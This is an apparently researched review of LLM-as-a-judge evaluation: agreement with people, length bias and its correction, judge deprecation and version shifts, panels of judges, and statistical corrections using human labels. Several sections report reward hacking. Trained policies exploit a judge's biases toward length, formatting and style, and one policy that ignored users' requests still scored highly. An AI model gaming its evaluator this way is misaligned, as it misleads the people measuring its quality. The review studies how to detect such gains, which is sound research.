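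That figure may make the judges look worse than they are. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, so one vote is a poor guide to what most people would prefer. But the cases where all twelve judges prefer the same answer should include many easy ones, on which people should also agree more often than usual. Collecting several votes per battle would help show how much of the disagreement comes from preferences that the judges share and voters don't.

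The analysis covers single verdicts, not rankings. But the high agreement among judges is a reason not to compare *Magis-Bench*'s 0.913, which measures agreement between judges, directly with Han and Kim's 0.67, which measures agreement with people.

### Tasks with and without a clear standard

Judges also agree more when they have something definite to check. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, gave 54 language models a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and asked how well the two answers matched. Three experts rated all 1,994 answers in the same way. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and several models did about as well, including GPT-4.1 at 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.77. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the kappas of 0.05 to 0.30 for Chatbot Arena, because the scale had three levels and some answers came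 from systems that hadn't seen the necessary documents. But the difference is very large, and judges rely much less on taste when they have a reference answer. The official rubrics in *Magis-Bench* probably had a similar effect.

Rankings depend much more on the judge in creative work. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, the rank correlation between LLM judges and panels of people was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models. The wording of the instructions also mattered, with prompts that rewarded clarity, brevity and structure favouring models like o3. The paper concludes that LLM judges shouldn't select or rank models for this kind of work.

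The task also affects which judge looks best. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record experts' preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. All 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences moved a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge's high rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will rank systems well on a different task.

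The usual way of reporting agreement can make judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's verdicts 79% to 85% of the time. Kappa corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally likely verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The best kappa on MT-Bench was 0.51, so chance can't explain the whole gap between percentage agreement and kappa. Ties may explain much of the rest, because Norman and colleagues excluded people's ties from the percentages but apparently included them in kappa. Judges seem to be better at picking a winner than at recognising when people see a tie, which is a weakness when two systems are close.

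Running the same judge again doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it favored the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Answer length had little effect on any of the 21 judges, though this was tested with one set of instructions and with the models' built-in reasoning turned off.

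### One judge, several reference models

The same judge can rank systems differently when the reference model changes. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank systems by their win rate against one reference model, which works well if the judge's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. But a judge might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its detail, and C over A for its readability.

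Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the AlpacaEval instructions. They found cycles on 4.0% of the instructions for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar models. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, both rates were above 20%. Part of the cause was a preference for answers in one position, but some cycles remained among verdicts that didn't change when the answers swapped places.

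When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, no complete cycles remained among their 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies did. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with the other, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. Instead, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models therefore tie when GPT-4o is the reference, but GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the reference.

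The team used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their place between any two rankings. This measure is strict because a move of one place counts as much as a move of ten. Similar models were again the most affected.

The remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the results. Xu and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for style. The table converts their tau rank correlations into numbers of model pairs, out of 190.

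| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, no length correction | Pairs in the wrong order, with length correction |
|---|---|---|
| One reference model (GPT-4 Turbo) | 35 | 17 |
| Every model against every other | 30 | 13 |

Comparing all the models with each other corrected four or five pairs. Adjusting the judge's verdicts for answer length corrected 17 or 18, although this may have helped more than usual because the human ranking had a similar adjustment. A full set of comparisons also requires much more judging, since a new model must be compared with every model already on the list. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy by choosing each opponent based on the results so far, so a new model on a list of 20 needs 5 opponents instead of 19.

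## What follows for results obtained with GPT-4 as the judge?

GPT-4 became the usual substitute for human graders in 2023, and Zheng and colleagues provided the early evidence for this use. They collected six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

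The other available judges were much less consistent than GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude v1 24%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed the MT-Bench scores GPT-4 gave beside ratings from human votes, and the two disagreed in places. GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5 Turbo slightly above Claude v1 (7.94 to 7.90), while human votes put Claude v1 ahead by 48 points, equivalent to winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

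### What the 85% covers

The figure leaves out ties and comparisons where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, which together made up more than a third of all comparisons. With these included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (63%). Guessing would give 33%.

The 85% is also an average over easy and hard pairs of models, since the six models ranged from LLaMA 13B, with no instruction training, to GPT-4 itself. Agreement was close to 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the most similar ones. Two versions of the same policy are usually a hard pair.

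GPT-4's score can miss some of what other tests measure, as Zheng and colleagues' own training runs show. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on different amounts of conversation and also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Training text, in tokens | GPT-4's MT-Bench score, out of 10 | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
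| Fine-tuned on all conversations | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on about 3,000 selected conversations doubled the score that GPT-4 gave the model on MT-Bench. Using 77 times as much text added another ten points on MMLU but almost nothing to the MT-Bench score. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model can quickly learn a style that GPT-4 likes, and they recommended using tests like MMLU alongside tests graded by an AI judge.

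The validation also involved ordinary models of the time, so it didn't test whether GPT-4's judgements would still match people's for a policy optimised to get high scores from GPT-4.

### Removing the effect of length

AlpacaEval originally made no correction for answer length, because people in its data also preferred longer answers. Once the leaderboard became popular, it was clear that a model could exploit this preference far more than human preferences justified. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

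In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of preferring the model = M + w × tanh(D / s) + I

M is the general difference between the model and the reference model, and I accounts for some instructions suiting one model better than the other. D is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and w measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set D to zero and recalculate the win rate.

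For example, suppose M is −0.4, I is zero and the length term is +0.6. The log-odds are 0.2, so the model wins 55% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the model wins 40% of the time.

The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates, from concise to detailed answers, to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although that increase could be chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while an open model from Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight.

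The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. It doesn't show that their developers intended this, because preference training often lengthens answers anyway, as it did in Google's comparison of human and AI labels.

The regression estimates w from each model's own answers. If nearly all of those are much longer than the reference answers, the equal-length win rate is an extrapolation. The correction also doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for lists. It can be gamed too. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left its best ones intact, its win rate was 3.7% without the correction but 25.9% with it. A safeguard in the published version reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.

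### Would another judge have produced the same leaderboard?

Dubois and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge five models on the AlpacaEval instructions. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, of four of these models against the fifth, the reference model GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
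| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and neither Claude nor Mistral ranked itself first. The gaps between models varied more. Mistral Large led the older GPT-4 by 2.5 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 11 when Mistral Large was. Five models of such different quality are also easy to rank consistently, as the larger studies of judge rankings showed.

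Even a correlation of 0.98 with human voters is weak evidence that a judge will correctly rank a model later tuned to it. Suppose a judge and the voters rank 38 models identically, and a developer adds a 39th that the voters rank 20th but the judge ranks 10th because the model exploits it. Ten other models each drop one place in the judge's ranking, so the squared rank differences add up to 110, and the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.99. The leaderboard as a whole would look about as trustworthy as before, even though it placed the new model ten places too high.

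Training against a judge can produce the features that judge scores highly without the quality that usually accompanies them. In an extreme case, GPT-4.1 gave high marks to the Llama policy that ignored users' requests. Training on GPT-4's answers can also inflate a score, and Tatsu Lab warned on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the judges it uses may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs.

### Cheaper judges trained to replace GPT-4

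Some researchers have fine-tuned small open models to replace GPT-4 as a judge. These judges can match or beat GPT-4 on test sets that resemble their training data. But they do worse than GPT-4 on unfamiliar tasks, are more easily biased, and adapt less well to new instructions, because they work more like classifiers for one task than like general graders. Good results on those test sets are therefore weak evidence that such a judge can replace GPT-4 elsewhere.

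The models being graded also change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects judges in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems with known answers. Each judge saw two solutions by the same model and had to choose the correct one. One set of solutions came from older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems per attempt, and the other came from newer or larger models, which solved about 45%.

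Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges in three ways, using the older models' solutions. All the resulting judges were less accurate on the newer models' solutions. Retraining on newer solutions always helped, so at least part of the drop occurred because the solutions were unfamiliar rather than harder to grade. Judges trained on the newer solutions did fairly well on the older ones. Accuracy also fell on questions from the same collection that hadn't appeared in training.

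The experiment covers only mathematics, and the losses may differ for open-ended answers. But it shows a drawback of keeping a fixed copy of a judge. Although the copy gives a stable scale for old results, it may become less accurate at grading answers from new models.

### Which versions of GPT-4 remain?

OpenAI has shut down the GPT-4 versions that the best-known leaderboards used as judges. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown dates for the older models. The company announced the January 2027 shutdowns in October 2026.

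| OpenAI model | Where it was used | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Arena-Hard's original reference model | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | AlpacaEval 2.0's judge and reference model | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini | Training judge in several rubric experiments | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge for HealthBench and Arena-Hard-V2 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI scheduled the remaining versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, along with the first GPT-4o, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. The two later versions of GPT-4o remain available until January. Fine-tuned versions of an OpenAI model shut down with their base model, so fine-tuning doesn't preserve it.

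Losing a reference model is less of a problem than losing a judge. AlpacaEval includes the reference answers with its instructions, so a new judge can still compare new models with them, but there is no way to get the old judge's verdicts on new answers once it is gone.

The benchmarks have adapted unevenly. Arena-Hard's older instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, list GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while the Meta and Yale experiment used GPT-4.1 for the newer Arena-Hard-V2. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*. AlpacaEval's software added a GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025, but its scores aren't comparable with the published ones. In July 2026, the documentation of EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, still listed the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as AlpacaEval's default judge, four months after OpenAI had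 shut that model down.

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, now grades responses automatically with a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes. Arena reports that this model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. That makes it a better substitute for those voters, though it may also have learned their weaknesses, such as a preference for attractive formatting.

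### A new judge brings a new scale

When a judge becomes unavailable, researchers usually have to continue with another, and *QUBRIC* shows how mixing the two judges' scores can mislead. Training improved results on the legal test PLawBench under both Claude Sonnet 4 and its replacement, Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 gave much lower scores. Someone who graded only the trained policy with Sonnet 4.6 would have compared its 41.3 with the starting model's 54.0 from Sonnet 4, and wrongly concluded that training had lowered the score by almost 13 points.

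Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having Sonnet 4.6 grade every policy in the later tables, including the starting model. They also warned readers not to compare scores across the two judges. Their check against human annotators suggests that the scores fell because Sonnet 4.6 is stricter. Out of 100 judgments on rubric criteria, Sonnet 4 wrongly rejected 13 and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected 18, while each wrongly accepted one. The sample is too small to measure the difference precisely.

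A newer version of a judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring models in two series, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and MiniMax from M2 to M2.7, on four sets of judgments with known labels. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next brought a reliable improvement, and only on two of the sets. None of the MiniMax updates made a measurable difference.

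Two equally accurate versions can still give different verdicts if they make their mistakes on different pairs. A score can also change because the software misreads the new judge's output. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many outputs the software could read and how often verdicts changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how updating a judge model changes individual scores. Old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The last column shows how much of the top 30% changed.

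| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Kendall's tau between versions | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments distinguished between them. A pipeline that used it would still have produced scores, but they would have contained almost no information.

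Some of this turnover would have happened without an update, because even a single version gives different scores when it grades the same proposal twice. The updates added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Rankings of language models should be steadier than these rankings of single proposals, since each model's score averages hundreds of answers.

The shift was also large between OpenAI's models, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.73 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4. In 33% of cases, the two disagreed on whether a proposal was above or below a fixed threshold. Adjusting the scores using 48 test proposals reduced this to 19%. Zhang and Yang suggest adjusting scores only when the new judge ranks proposals in the same order as the old one. If the order has changed, they recommend scoring everything again, and if the new judge no longer distinguishes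 good work from bad, they advise against using it.

A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even when its version stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the share of verdicts that change differs about 40-fold across judges. For Claude Haiku on Arena-Hard, about 0.4% of 5,000 verdicts ever changed.

### Reading a result that GPT-4 graded

A published win rate is still a record of what one version of GPT-4 preferred. Studies of GPT-4's own behaviour as a judge, such as measurements of preference leakage, need only that record. Large differences between models that didn't learn from GPT-4's verdicts or answers are also fairly reliable, because GPT-4 agreed best with people and other judges in those cases. AlpacaFarm's main findings about people's preferences don't depend on GPT-4's grades, since people also graded the models in that study.

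A lead of a few points needs a second grading, and so does any large gain by a policy that learned from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-4 works as well as learning from its preferences also needs a second grading, because GPT-4 provided the answers, the preferences and the grades. The same applies to claims that longer training kept helping, since people saw a decline in AlpacaFarm that GPT-4's verdicts did not show. For old AlpacaEval results, the length correction may change the conclusion without any new grading.

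A second grading has to include both the baseline and the improved model, and how much it can establish depends on what the researchers saved.

| What survives | What someone can still do |
|---|---|
| Answers and GPT-4's individual verdicts | Grade the answers with a new judge and see where it disagrees with GPT-4 |
| Answers only | Grade them with a new judge, without a verdict-by-verdict comparison |
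| Verdicts and answer lengths only | Recalculate the uncertainty and correct for length |
| The trained models only | Generate and grade new answers, which changes the answers and the judge at once |
| The published win rate only | Nothing beyond quoting it |

Many AlpacaEval users should have the answers and verdicts they need, because the software reads a model's answers from a file and saves the judge's verdicts in the same folder, according to its PyPI page. Without saved answers, results for closed models are the hardest to recover. For example, OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026, and most researchers won't be able to generate new answers from it after that.

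Until 14 January 2027, anyone who kept answers graded by GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 can still have the old judge and its replacement grade the same set, and measure how much the grades differ.

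## How can a researcher tell a real gain from one that only one judge sees?

Suppose a policy's win rate against a reference model rises from 40% to 62% under its training judge, measured on 500 comparisons before training and 500 after. The researcher wants to know how much of that 22-point gain would appear under other evaluators. Checks range from an hour's reading to collecting thousands of human judgments, and the more laborious ones can reveal problems that the quick ones miss.

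### Reading the answers and changing the judge

Reading some of the answers takes very little effort, and it was how the Meta and Yale team discovered that one of its highest-scoring policies was ignoring users' requests. Reading also exposes repeated headings and placeholder lists, but it won't show whether a fluent medical answer is correct, or whether a win rate rose by 3 points or 10.

The next step is to have a judge from another developer grade the same saved answers, including those from before training. If this held-out judge gives the policy 41% before training and 50% after, the gain is 9 points, or 41% of the gain under the training judge.

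Some of the missing 13 points probably come from the policy learning to exploit errors that only the training judge makes. The share is only a rough guide, because a noisy judge also shrinks real gains. If the held-out judge got 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, a true gain of 15 points would appear as 9. A second judge is therefore better for detecting whether a gain has vanished or reversed than for measuring how much of it is real.

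A second judge can't reveal a bias that it shares with the first. Changing the question as well as the judge helps a little. A researcher who trains on rubrics can also collect a second set of verdicts by having the judge compare the answers without the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, doing this reversed the panel's preference.

### Grading the checkpoints

A policy may have been better halfway through training than at the end. A researcher can save a copy every 25 or 50 steps, have both judges grade each one, and keep the copy from the point where the held-out judge's scores stopped rising. In the experiments with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this would have avoided most of the later decline. It wouldn't have helped in the Meta and Yale experiment, where both judges rewarded the same fault.

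Small samples can make the chosen copy look better than it is. With 300 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 points. If ten copies are equally good and their sampling errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 4.4 points better than its true win rate. Testing every copy on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the winner still needs a test on new prompts. Preferably, a third judge should grade that test, because the second one has already influenced which copy the researcher kept.

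### A signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, a signal that needs no second judge. It compares the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric in its instructions.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy, with the rubric and without it:

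gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. A gap of −0.4 means that removing the rubric makes each token about two-thirds as probable on average, since exp(−0.4) is 0.67. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes with the rubric. A policy that learns to exploit the judge's errors is less likely to close the gap, which may be why the gap helps identify real gains.

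In each of the four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap always peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked in mid-training, while the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end.

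The team repeated the medical experiment with larger policies. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step with 14 billion parameters, while with 32 billion the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Across the three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its own peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The benefit was small because the panel's scores had mostly levelled off by then.

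The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel graded those answers at ten checkpoints in the two runs with GPT-4o-mini and found their quality steady. Even the untrained model scored higher with the rubric than any trained policy did without it. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

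Tests of the method have covered only Qwen2.5 policies with 7 to 32 billion parameters, medical and science questions, and one run per condition. The method also needs a rubric and can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Why more judges add little

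*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for using several judges. Its panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three small models from different developers. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chat models was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters, with a tau of 0.78 against GPT-4's 0.67. The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

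But Haiku alone had kappas of 0.75 to 0.89, nearly the same as the panel's. GPT-4's lowest kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the prompt told the model not to overthink. The results show that three cheap judges could replace an expensive one, but they are only weak evidence that judges from different developers cancel out each other's errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they do. The panel had nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

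effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct label. The correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges provided as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. Five judges were already equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, and with this correlation no number of judges could exceed the equivalent of 2.6.

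| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The majority vote beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The majority vote in Han and Kim's study didn't beat the best single judges either. But a researcher needs labelled data to find out which judge is best, so a panel may still be a sensible choice when no labelled data is available.

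Kohli's results also weaken the case for choosing a held-out judge from another developer. Judges from different developers had only slightly less correlated errors (0.39 on average) than judges from the same developer (0.44). The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

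People disagree on many items in these datasets, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. All the tasks were choices between fixed options, and the correlation could differ for essays or long reports.

Larger panels don't seem to help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges amounted to only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same three kinds of language task. Choosing the judges more carefully helped a little. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong judges that made similar mistakes with individually weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

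*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern in rubric grading. Taking the median verdict of three or four judges never reliably beat the most accurate single judge. In 82 of the 83 cases where a specialised judge called Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three larger language models gave the same wrong answer.

A panel's disagreements still help people decide which items to check. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the rest. But the 9% error rate on unanimous items was far above the 0.02% that independent judges would have produced, and someone who checked only the disputed items would miss those errors.

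Human labels can also show which judges to trust for which texts. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) predicts which of ten judges will agree with human experts on each text, then averages the scores of the most promising ones. On summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, this matched human scores better than any single judge or fixed panel. The predictors learned from human scores of similar texts, so they may be less reliable on texts from a policy that has learned new ways to please a judge.

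### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

An answer key or a set of software tests can reveal a bias that every judge shares, and is easy to use where one exists, as in Wang's mathematics experiment. But a key can't measure tone, clarity or the quality of advice, so those need human graders.

People don't have to grade everything. With a method called *prediction-powered inference*, they grade a small random sample, and the researcher uses it to correct the judge's average on a much larger one. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0,

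corrected win rate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small sample

Suppose a judge prefers a policy's outputs in 55% of 5,000 comparisons. On 200 other comparisons, the judge prefers them 56% of the time and people prefer them 48% of the time. The judge's win rate is 8 points too high on the small sample, so the corrected win rate for the large one is 55 − 8 = 47%.

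If the judge and the people disagree on 40 of those 200 comparisons, the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone. The best weighted average of these two estimates has a standard error of 2.8 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 310 of them, so using the judge saves about 110 labels.

Better judges save more, but there is a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can be worth at most

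1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. In the example ρ² is 0.37, so the maximum is 1.6. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the system it grades. The maximum is then 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge accepts five of the ten wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, half of its rejections are mistakes. Despite the 90% agreement, adding the judge's verdicts then makes each human label only as informative as 1.25 human labels used alone.

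The proof doesn't cover every comparison of win rates. For example, it doesn't apply to a policy that wins 46% of its comparisons if the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. Still, when Dorner and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, they found that the judge could save less than half of the labels for each of the six models. A judge can save more than half if checking an answer is much easier than writing one, or if the judge is far stronger than the system it grades.

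The correction is still needed when agreement is high. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of comparisons could, in the worst case, overrate one system by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without more information about its errors, only differences above 30 points would be sure to reflect a real difference between the systems.

The size of the error can also change during training, so people need to label answers from both the old and the new policy. A correction measured only on the old policy would miss any judge errors the new one has learned to exploit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false acceptance into the estimate, and allows different rates for different kinds of answers.

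The correction makes the judge's average match the verdicts of the people who supplied the labels, including their biases, so labels from physicians could give a different corrected result than labels from casual website visitors.

### How many human comparisons are enough?

Suppose people now grade the policy from the start of this section, again with 500 independent comparisons before training and 500 after. They give it 42% and 46%. For win rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of a gain is

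√(p₁(1 − p₁)/500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/500)

which is about 3.1 percentage points for all three evaluators.

| Evaluator | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% interval | Share of the training judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 40% | 62% | 22 | 16 to 28 | 100% |
| Held-out judge | 41% | 50% | 9 | 3 to 15 | 41% |
| People | 42% | 46% | 4 | −2 to 10 | 18% |

The human gain can't be distinguished from zero, because its interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. The training may still have worked, because a test of this size would detect a true gain of 4 points only about a quarter of the time. The 18% share is just as uncertain, with an interval from about −10% to 47%.

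The results show that the training judge overstated the gain. Its figure is 18 points above the human one, with a standard error of 4.4 points on that difference. The held-out judge's figure is 5 points above the human one, which could be chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain, the researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 2,450

comparisons for each version of the policy, or 4,900 in total. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict when wins and losses are equally likely.

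People could instead compare the old and new answers directly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, win rates of 42% and 46% against the same reference model imply that the new policy beats the old one about 54% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 comparisons, a quarter as many, but they wouldn't show how either policy compares with the reference model.

A developer who needs a result sooner can publish the judge's figure as provisional. Arena does this for new models. Its reward model produces their first scores in under an hour, and Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.
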